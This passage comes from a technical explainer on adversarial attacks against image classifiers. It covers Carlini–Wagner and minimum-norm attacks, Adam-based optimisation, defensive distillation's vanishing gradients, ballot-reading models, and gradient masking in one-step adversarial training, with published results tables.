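No single value would work for all images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the attack on MNIST and found that the best values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,000-fold range. Adversarially trained models often needed higher values.

### How Adam takes a step

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed the optimiser for training on noisy gradients. It keeps two moving averages for each variable, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

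mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ,
qₜ = β₂qₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ².

Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them for the low start and then moves the variable:

m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ),  q̂ₜ = qₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ),
wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − α · m̂ₜ/(√q̂ₜ + 10⁻⁸).

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so the first average reflects roughly the last ten gradients and the second roughly the last thousand. At the first step, m is 0.1g and q is 0.001g², so using m/√q uncorrected would make the step about 3.2 times α. The correction reduces it to α. The constant 10⁻⁸ keeps the division stable when the gradients are tiny.

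Dividing by the typical size of the gradient makes the step almost independent of that size. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) works through the case of a constant gradient b, in which the raw averages are (1 − β₁ᵗ)b and (1 − β₂ᵗ)b². The correction turns them into exactly b and b², so every step has length α|b|/(|b| + 10⁻⁸). For b = 10⁻⁶, that is α/1.01, or 99% of α. The table compares Adam with plain gradient descent and with the signed steps of PGD, all with the same α.

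| Constant gradient | Plain gradient descent | Adam | Signed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α | α | α |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001α | 0.99α | α |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000001α | 0.5α | α |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000000001α | 0.01α | α |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A defence that shrinks the gradient by a factor of a million would stall plain gradient descent but hardly slow Adam. A gradient that is exactly zero from the start stops both. If the gradient vanishes partway through a run, Adam keeps moving for a few steps because its updates include an average of earlier gradients. Defensive distillation often produces gradients that round to exactly zero, so Carlini and Wagner's attack on it succeeded because it used logits, not because it used Adam.

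Near a peak or valley, where the gradient keeps changing sign, Adam's steps shrink, whereas signed steps keep their full length. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1, the average m settles at about 0.05 in size while q stays at 1, so Adam's steps shrink to about 5% of α. Kingma and Ba describe this as a form of automatic step-size reduction.

### Seven objectives, three pixel methods

Carlini and Wagner tested every combination of objective and pixel method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They published only the MNIST figures because the objectives ranked in the same order on both datasets. The table shows the average L2 distance and success rate when the target was a randomly chosen wrong class.

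| Objective | tanh variable | Clipped | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Margin between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Smoothed margin between probabilities | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| Target's shortfall from probability 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Rescaled log-probability of the target | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
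| Margin between logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| Smoothed margin between logits | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

Among the four objectives that always succeeded, cross-entropy performed worst, needing changes about 20–27% larger than the logit margin did. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer, but the three objectives based directly on probabilities failed on a quarter to a half of the attempts, and their average distances count only the successes. The method of keeping pixel values in range mattered less. For the logit margin, projection gave slightly smaller changes than the tanh variable, while clipping inside the objective was clearly worse.

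They attribute this to the difficulty of balancing the two terms. Along a straight line from a clean image to an adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the clean image and steep near the adversarial one. With an objective based on that probability, the attack changes the image only if c is enormous, and the same c then overwhelms the distance term once the curve steepens. For the objective that measures how far the probability falls below 0.5, c averaged a million.

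Carlini and Wagner apply the same reasoning to cross-entropy, but it fits less well. The logarithm cancels the flat part of the curve, so while the target's probability is close to zero, cross-entropy falls by about 1 whenever the target's logit rises by 1. The lack of a floor, as in the example above, is a likelier cause. Untargeted attacks, which raise the cross-entropy of the true class, do have a flat start. Rony and colleagues point out that a confident model starts with a very low loss, which then grows by several orders of magnitude during the attack, making a suitable step size hard to find.

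Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam all found equally good solutions, but Adam converged much faster. For each image in the comparison, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 Adam steps for each, a total of 200,000 gradients. Most of these steps were a precaution, because Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

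### Results on undefended models

They then compared complete attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, using networks with no defence. For FGSM and the basic iterative method, they searched for the smallest ε that produced the target class and recorded a failure only if no ε worked. The table gives success rates for random targets, with the average L∞ size of the successful changes in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
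|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42% (0.26) | 51% (0.029) | 2% (0.064) |
| Basic iterative method | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.014) | 99% (0.01) |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ version | 100% (0.16) | 100% (0.013) | 100% (0.006) |

FGSM failed on 58% of the digits because no step in the direction of the first gradient, however large, reached the target class. Against the hardest target for each image, its success rate fell to 0% on MNIST and 1% on CIFAR-10, while the basic iterative method stayed at 100%. Recomputing the gradient therefore accounts for nearly all the gain in success rate. The attack that uses Adam needed smaller changes than the basic iterative method, by about 7% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on ImageNet.

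The L∞ norm depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so its gradient does not reduce the second-largest change, and the optimiser ends up alternating between the two. In the L∞ version of their attack, Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ, and lower τ by 10% whenever all the changes are below it.

Their L2 version also succeeded on every image, with average distances of 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, its average distance was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, a multi-step attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary.

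### Smallest change or largest loss

A 100% success rate means something different for a minimum-change attack than for PGD. With no limit on distance, an attacker can make almost any classifier err, so robustness is measured by how far the image had to move. PGD's success rate counts only the errors found within a distance limit.

The minimum-change problem is harder to solve because, as Rony and colleagues explain, a limit on δ is easy to enforce by projection, whereas no simple projection can enforce a condition on the model's answer. However, one run estimates robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose an attack finds errors on four images at distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Robust accuracy is then 50% at ε = 0.35 and 25% at ε = 0.5. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, call the graph of robust accuracy against ε a robustness evaluation curve. A PGD run gives one point on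 it. Each distance is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so the curve, like any measured robust accuracy, can be too high but not too low.

### Adam with a fixed budget

Adam can also raise the loss within a fixed budget. Qin and colleagues kept PGD's random start and projection but replaced the signed step with Adam's:

δ ← Project(δ + η · Adam(∇L(x + δ, y))),

where Adam(·) is the ratio m̂/(√q̂ + 10⁻⁸). Their untargeted attack used η = 0.1 for 100 steps, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50, and repeated this from 20 random starts, which takes 4,000 gradients per image. With ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031, a full step of 0.1 carries a pixel from anywhere in its range to the edge. The early steps therefore explore the corners of the allowed region, and the later ones make fine adjustments. Qin and colleagues reported that Adam consistently gave a stronger attack than signed steps, and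 that shrinking the step helped most when a defence had obscured the gradient.

In later measurements, signed steps instead produced stronger attacks than Adam. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) compared the two on six adversarially trained models, using eight attacks of 100 steps each. Accuracy was lower with signed steps in all 48 comparisons, by 0.6 to 6.5 percentage points. On one CIFAR-10 model under the cross-entropy attack, for example, accuracy was 72.26% with Adam and 70.65% with signed steps.

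The two set-ups differ in more than the optimiser. The 2024 experiments used a tanh function to keep the change within the budget. The function's slope approaches zero near the edge of the budget, where strong L∞ changes tend to lie. Qin and colleagues used projection, a falling step size and many restarts. Neither result shows that one optimiser is better in general, and an evaluator can try both.

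### Faster minimum-change attacks

Most of the Carlini–Wagner attack's computation comes from repeating the whole optimisation for each c. Rony and colleagues removed c. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), takes a gradient step of fixed length and then rescales the change to the current radius. It multiplies the radius by 1 − γ if the image is already adversarial and by 1 + γ if not. Near the boundary the two updates alternate, and with γ = 0.05 each pair multiplies the radius by 0.9975, which gradually refines the result. On 1,000 ImageNet images, untargeted DDN took under 10 minutes and found smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which took over 35 hours.

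Pintor (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, used an adaptive radius for the L∞, L1 and L0 norms as well (L0 counts the altered values). Mura and colleagues then made that attack's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable, and automatically searched for the best settings for each model. On 12 robust models, the tuned attack found smaller adversarial changes than the competing attacks.

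### Ensembles in 2026

An attack that finds the smallest change on one image may do poorly on the next. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore combined several minimum-change attacks and kept the shortest distance that any of them found for each image. They began with seven attacks, including DDN and Pintor's, and added random restarts and runs aimed at particular classes. A greedy procedure then divided a fixed number of queries among the attacks, giving more at each stage to the attack that brought the largest improvement per query. A query is one forward or one backward pass, so the largest ensemble, at 12,000 queries, uses about 6,000 gradients per image, or 3% of Carlini and Wagner's 200,000.

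The minimum-change ensembles were built on 17 robust models and compared on 13 others with AutoAttack, a widely used suite of four attacks that works at one fixed ε. At AutoAttack's standard budgets, the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat it on all 13 models under L2, leaving accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. On one ImageNet model, accuracy was 15.5% under the ensemble and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Under L1, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models. Under L∞ it did so on only 5, and was 0.2 points weaker on average.

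The full curves also show that a ranking can depend heavily on the chosen budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

Extra queries can only lower a model's curve, so an evaluator can sometimes stop early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, further queries to the new defence from the same ensemble cannot reverse the order. A stronger attack still could, because the established defence's curve is only an upper bound on its robustness.

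All the attacks in these ensembles follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles do not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure the gradient or include steps with no derivative.

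## Defensive distillation and vanishing gradients

Defensive distillation is a way of training a classifier that stopped several attacks, including multi-step ones, while leaving the adversarial examples in place. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from distillation, a method for compressing a large network into a small one. Both methods add a constant T, called the temperature, to the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities:

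pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)).

An ordinary classifier uses T = 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network on the usual labels with T set high, for example to 100.
2. Run this network on the training images and record its probabilities at the same T.
3. Train a second network of the same shape, also at that T, with the recorded probabilities as its labels.
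4. Deploy the second network with T = 1.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than a plain label. A badly written 7, for instance, might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". Papernot and colleagues expected training on these probabilities to stop the second network from fitting individual images too tightly, so that its output would change more smoothly around them. They showed that, for fixed logits, the derivatives of the probabilities shrink as T grows. They expected the trained weights to keep this low sensitivity after T went back to 1, though they said this needed further analysis.

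### Why the logits grow

Training adjusts the logits to suit the temperature. Suppose an ordinary two-class network gives the true class a logit 10 higher than the other, which makes its probability 0.99995. At T = 100, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so a network needs a gap of 1,000 to reach the same probability. Deploying the network at T = 1 removes the division but leaves the gap at 1,000.

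Carlini and Wagner measured this growth and found that the L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as large.

Dividing every logit by the same positive number does not change which one is largest. The second network therefore assigns each image the same class at T = 1 as at T = 100, so resetting the temperature removes no adversarial examples. It changes only the probabilities and the gradients that attackers compute from them.

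### From small gradients to zero

For two classes, write G for the gap between the true class's logit and the other one. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᴳ), and its gradient with respect to the image is

∇L = −∇G / (1 + eᴳ).

When G = 10, the factor 1/(1 + eᴳ) is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. FGSM and PGD still work at that scale, since they use only the signs of the gradient's entries. When G = 1,000, the factor is about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, an error called underflow. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, so the image stays the same no matter how many steps the attack takes. A random start moves the image once, but the attack stops there if the gap at the new point is still too large.

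In 32-bit arithmetic, underflow to zero begins at a logit gap of about 104, or about 87 on hardware that discards the smallest numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic it begins at about 745, so a gap of 1,000 causes underflow there too.

Rounding distorts the gradient before underflow does. The gradient has two parts, one that lowers the true class's logit and one that raises the other logit. When the gap between the logits passes about 17, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the first part disappears, so the attack still changes the input but in a worse direction. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify underflow and rounding as key reasons why attacks that use cross-entropy overestimate robustness.

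### The evidence for the defence

Papernot and colleagues tested distillation with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a multi-step attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. At each step, it picks the pixels whose change would do most to push the model towards a target class. They attacked 100 images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, and counted an attack as failed if it needed to change more than 112 values. The table gives the attack's success rate.

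| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on clean images by less than 1.4 points. At temperature T = 1 it gave little or no protection, so almost all of the benefit came from the temperature rather than the more informative labels.

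The defence also appeared to stop one-step attacks. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, ran FGSM on all 10,000 MNIST test digits with ε = 0.3. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of them against an ordinary network and on under 1.5% against a network distilled at T = 100.

In the original paper, Papernot and colleagues had already found that at T = 100 the mean gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother. But a logit gap of about 92 is enough to push the softmax factor below 10⁻⁴⁰ no matter how steeply the logits change, and they ran their computations in 32-bit arithmetic.

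### Which attacks recovered

Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, which appeared in the same month as the FGSM results. They divided the logits by T before the softmax and computed JSMA's gradients from the resulting probabilities. They also simplified the formula for ranking pixels and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. The modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, but they warn that they had tuned it for distilled networks.

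In their longer paper on the Carlini–Wagner attack, they examined why each older attack had failed.

| Attack | Gradients | Why it failed | After dividing the logits by T |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | many | cross-entropy gradient is zero | works |
| DeepFool | many | gradient of the probabilities is zero | not reported |
| JSMA on probabilities | many | gradient of the probabilities is zero | works, with the other changes above |
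| JSMA on logits | many | poor choice of pixels | not reported |
| FGSM | one | cross-entropy gradient is zero | still fails |

These five attacks failed because of the quantity whose gradient they followed. The number of steps cannot explain the failures, since four of the attacks were iterative. L-BFGS also worked again, without any division by T, when Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy with their logit-based loss.

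The version of JSMA that uses logits avoids the softmax, so its gradient does not vanish. Carlini and Wagner point out that this version treats all changes in the logits as equally important. It may reject a useful pixel because changing that pixel raises a class's logit from −100 to −90, even though the class's probability stays practically zero. They argue that larger logits magnify this flaw. But multiplying every logit by exactly 100 would not change how the attack ranks pixels, so the distilled network's logits must also differ in some other way.

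Dividing the logits by T restores a usable gradient, but distillation still stopped FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner write that they are "unable to explain this phenomenon". Strong curvature near the image could produce this result, but they do not report measuring it. Stronger attacks found adversarial examples for every image.

### A 100% success rate

Those stronger attacks were Carlini and Wagner's own, which follow the difference between two logits and so have no softmax factor to vanish. Logits that are 100 times larger only make the gradient of this difference larger, and the attack compensates by searching for the constant c, which balances the loss against distance. All three versions succeeded on 100% of inputs for networks distilled at T = 100. The table gives the average size of the change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class.

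| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner compare these distances and conclude that distillation added almost no value. This fits the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ changes grew by about 80%, so distillation may have made that network somewhat harder to attack. The L∞ change was still only about 6 pixel levels out of 255, so the network was far from the near-immunity that the JSMA results had suggested.

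They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures (T) from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as T rose, as in the original paper, but the average distance to the adversarial examples found by their L2 attack had a correlation of only −0.05 with T. Raising the temperature made the weaker attack fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further from the original inputs.

### Attacking through another model

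A transfer attack does not use the defended network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary network trained on half of the MNIST data and varied κ, the margin by which the target class's logit must exceed all others. The transfer rate to a second ordinary network, trained on the other half, rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. The transfer rate to a distilled network reached 100%, but only at κ = 40.

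The attack succeeded without using the distilled network's gradients, which confirms that the network still had adversarial examples. The higher κ is consistent with distillation giving a little real protection, and it means the attacker probably had to make larger changes.

### The defenders' reply

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence with transfer or optimisation attacks, and that it had destroyed the gradients some attacks needed instead of reducing the model's error. Their new version keeps the temperature at T = 1 throughout and adds an "outlier" class for suspicious inputs.

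The first network now processes each training image 20 times with dropout, which switches off a random set of units on each pass, and the variance of the logits measures its uncertainty about the image. The second network's labels divide the probability between the true class and an outlier class. The outlier's share is 0.9 times the image's uncertainty divided by the highest uncertainty in the training set. An image with half the maximum uncertainty therefore gets 0.55 for its true class and 0.45 for "outlier". An extra term in the training loss is meant to help against very small changes to an image.

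On MNIST, the new network classified 97.28% of clean digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for an ordinary one, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% as outliers. It correctly classified or flagged a large fraction of FGSM and JSMA examples with an L2 change below 4. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded at some settings.

Papernot and McDaniel found similar error rates under white-box and transfer attacks, and took this as evidence that the new version was less prone to gradient masking. The evidence is reasonable, because a network that only masks its gradients should have a much higher error rate under transfer attacks than under white-box ones. But their evaluation, which they called preliminary, covered one small network on one easy dataset. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of defences, states that researchers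 no longer consider defensive distillation reliable on its own.

### Large logits in other models

A model trained without distillation can also have very large logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on a published CIFAR-10 model. The gradient was zero for almost every input value, so the attack had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant alone made the attack work.

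The error can be large. Yu and colleagues measured 79.12% robust accuracy for a defence called neural level sets under 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.07% with the logit margin.

Yu and colleagues also fixed the cross-entropy loss. Before each step, their attack divides the logits by the current gap between the two largest and multiplies them by a number t, treating the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient. With t = 1, the rescaled gap is always 1, which gives a softmax factor of about 0.27 in the two-class case. This attack reduced the accuracy of the neural level sets model to 40.15%. They then derived the t that minimises the worst-case relative error. For two classes it is about 1.28, which makes the gradient only 4% larger than t = 1 does. The further drop in accuracy was correspondingly small, to 40.12%.

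### Ballot-reading models in 2025

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found the same failure in models with no defence, and they believe they are the first to report this. They trained six classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in the bubble beside a choice on a ballot. Their imagined attacker works at a ballot printer and adds a faint pattern that makes an empty bubble count as a vote. As far as they know, no real voting machine uses these models.

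Even a low success rate could matter here. In one of their examples, the leading candidate is 2 points ahead and 12% of voters leave the race blank. Under their assumptions about how voters respond when the machine rejects a ballot, an attack that fools the classifier on a tenth of the altered ballots could reverse the result, so a robust accuracy of 90% would be too low.

The task is easy, and most of the models learned to classify clear marks with almost total confidence. Mahmood and colleagues traced the effect through the final layer of a ResNet-20. For one image, the two logits were 49.218 and −48.582, a gap of 97.8. The second class's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computed probability and gradient were both zero. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.516 and −18.059 gave a second-class probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and a non-zero gradient.

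They then counted how many bubbles gave a zero gradient at the first step of PGD, using models trained only on clear marks. ResNet-20 had a zero gradient on all 500 filled and all 500 empty bubbles. A small three-layer convolutional network had a zero gradient on every filled bubble but on none of the empty ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

The main tests used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The largest budget was ε = 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so a working attack should bring accuracy to zero. The table shows accuracy at that budget for models trained only on clear marks and for models also trained on artificial marks that were hard to classify.

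| Model | Clear marks, cross-entropy | Clear marks, logit difference | Harder marks added, cross-entropy | Harder marks added, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 0% | 45.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |
| Linear classifier and two vision transformers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three-layer network's 50% accuracy on clear marks matches its zero gradients, which affected exactly one of its two classes. On the ResNet-20 trained on clear marks, ordinary PGD and the momentum attack also left accuracy at 100%, yet FGSM reduced it to zero. This result is surprising because a zero gradient should have stopped FGSM too, and Mahmood and colleagues do not explain it.

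They repaired the attack by changing its loss. They began with Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits ratio, which divides the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. This makes the loss independent of the logits' overall scale. A two-class model has no third logit, so they kept only the numerator, which is the untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's logit margin. This version is still vulnerable to extreme scaling, but it reduced the accuracy of all six models to zero at the largest budget.

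Replacing cross-entropy with the logit difference mattered most for the ResNet-20 trained with the harder marks. At ε = 8/255, a change too faint to notice on screen, its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 0%. The ResNet-20 trained on clear marks kept 99.5% accuracy under the logit difference at ε = 16/255 and 92.1% at 32/255. Cross-entropy had given 100% at both budgets, so its figures were nearly right even though its gradients had vanished.

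## Why training on one-step attacks hides the gradient

Adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples that an attack generates from the model's current weights. Models trained on one-step examples resist one-step attacks very well but barely resist multi-step attacks. One-step training leaves the gradient at full size but turns it in a direction that doesn't help the attacker, whereas defensive distillation made the gradient vanish.

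### The ImageNet experiment

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, replacing half the images in each batch of 32 with one-step adversarial examples aimed at the least likely class. They drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 pixel levels, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8.

| Attack | Gradients | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
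|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Least likely class, one step | 1 | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Least likely class, many steps | 10 | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 10 | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The adversarially trained network was almost as accurate against the one-step attack as on clean images, but its accuracy fell to 3.0% against the multi-step version of the same attack, barely above the undefended network's 1.8%. Against the basic iterative method, it was slightly less accurate than the undefended network at all four budgets tested.

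The trained network's accuracy against the one-step attack was 73.5% at ε = 2 and 74.5% at ε = 8. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, which suggests that the one-step attack missed some adversarial examples at ε = 8.

Training on any of the one-step methods increased robustness to all the others that Kurakin and colleagues tested, so the network had not simply memorised one attack. When they trained on multi-step examples, the network gained no robustness and became less accurate on clean images. They suggested that multi-step training might require much larger networks.

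### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found a different fault when they used FGSM for both training and testing. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8, so the attack raised its accuracy.

FGSM uses the true label to compute its change to the image, so the change carries information about that label. Because the change is a simple function of the image and the label, a network trained on millions of examples can learn to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an example made with the true label but misclassifies the matching example made without it.

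The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with the least-likely-class method, which never uses the true label. Accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under attack. The effect also disappeared under multi-step attacks, probably because they change images in more varied and less predictable ways. The researchers recommend replacing the true label with the model's own prediction when testing with a one-step attack.

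Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier MNIST network also leaked labels, but only 79 in 10,000 at ε = 0.3. Errors far outnumbered these leaks, so nobody had noticed them. Label leaking cannot explain the 74.5% in the table above, because that attack did not use the true label.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found the explanation in the training objective itself. One-step adversarial training looks for the weights that

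minimise the average of L(x + δ₁, y),

where δ₁ is the change that the one-step attack makes. The attack computes δ₁ from the model's gradient, so δ₁ depends on the weights too. Training can therefore lower this loss in two ways:

- It can lower the loss everywhere within the budget, which makes the model robust.
- It can alter the gradient at the clean image so that the attack lands on a harmless point, while the loss stays high elsewhere within the budget.

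A flexible enough network can reach the minimum by either route, and the objective does not favour the first. Tramèr and colleagues call the second kind of solution a degenerate minimum. They compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

A model with one input value shows how small the distortion can be. Let ε = 1. The loss is flat when δ is below −0.05, falls at rate 1 between −0.05 and 0.05, and rises at rate 1 above 0.05. The slope at the clean input is −1, so FGSM moves to δ = −1, and its linear estimate predicts a gain of 1. The true gain is 0.05, because the loss is flat beyond δ = −0.05. An attack that starts at δ = 0.5, where the slope is +1, climbs to δ = 1. The loss there is 0.90 above its value at the clean input, because it falls by 0.05 between δ = 0 and δ = 0.05 and then rises by 0.95. Training on FGSM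 examples would therefore include a rise of only 0.05, when the worst case is 0.90.

Taking smaller steps from the clean input does not help in this example, because the attack stops at −0.05, where the slope becomes zero. A random start helps because it can land above 0.05. If the starting point is drawn uniformly from the budget, the chance of this is 47.5% for a single start and 99.8% for at least one of ten restarts.

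### Measuring the distortion

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this solution in Kurakin and colleagues' trained network. They could not compute the true maximum of the loss, so they used the loss from a multi-step attack instead. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the multi-step loss in an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% in the adversarially trained one. They also trained a second network, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way, which lowered the average from 17% to 8%.

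The directions of the two attacks were also less similar in the trained model. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.13 in the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 in the trained one.

The network trained on one-step attacks had an average gradient norm of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network, so a flat loss does not explain why its gradient was less informative. Plots of the loss around individual images showed that it curved sharply close to the clean image.

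Transfer attacks gave further evidence that the gradient was hidden. One-step examples made on an ordinary Inception v4 caused errors on 36.3% of images in the adversarially trained Inception v3, while examples made from the v3's own gradient caused errors on only 26.6%. The ordinary Inception v3 showed the usual pattern, with more errors on examples made from its own gradient (69.6%) than on transferred ones (43.8%). Kurakin and colleagues had hoped that their network would resist black-box attacks, because multi-step examples transferred poorly, but it was still vulnerable to transferred one-step examples.

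Examples made on the adversarially trained Inception v3 were also weaker against other models. An ordinary Inception ResNet v2 misclassifies about 20% of clean images. Its error rate was 38.0% on examples made on an ordinary Inception v3 and 30.8% on those made on the adversarially trained one. The drop means that the attack itself had become worse, because a network that had only learned to recognise FGSM-like patterns would still produce examples that fooled other models.

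### A random step before the gradient

If the distortion lies close to the clean image, an attack can step away before computing its gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' random-step attack, R+FGSM, does this in two moves:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise),
x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y)).

The first move shifts every pixel up or down by α at random, and the second uses the remaining budget for an ordinary FGSM step. The attack still computes only one gradient. In the one-dimensional example with α = 0.5, it first moves to 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. From 0.5 it gains 0.90 and from −0.5 it gains 0.05, so its average gain is about 0.48.

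The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images for the least-likely-class version, with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2.

| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

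On the trained Inception v3, adding the random step more than doubled the error rate, even though that step used half of the budget without any information about the model. A random step followed by a gradient step also caused more errors than two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the local gradients are "worse than random directions" for finding adversarial examples. This is true of the trained Inception v3 but not of the trained Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps did better than a random step followed by a gradient step.

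Training on R+FGSM, the stronger attack, did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples until it classified more than 90% of them correctly. Its accuracy was 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

### Training on other models' examples

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. In each batch, the adversarial examples come either from the network being trained or from one of two or three fixed, pre-trained networks. Attacks on the fixed networks do not depend on the weights being trained, so training cannot make those attacks weaker.

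The ensemble method reduced errors under transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues tried 20 attacks made on networks not used in training, and recorded the highest error rate. For Inception ResNet v2, that rate was 34.5% with ordinary one-step training and 27.0% with the ensemble method. The ensemble-trained network came first among 70 submissions in an early round of a 2017 competition on defences against black-box attacks.

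Ensemble training also made the gradient more informative by removing part of its distortion. The one-step attack's share of the multi-step loss rose from 8% to 14% in this network, and from 7% to as much as 18% in Inception v3. But white-box multi-step attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's weights, still succeeded about as often as before.

### Catastrophic overfitting

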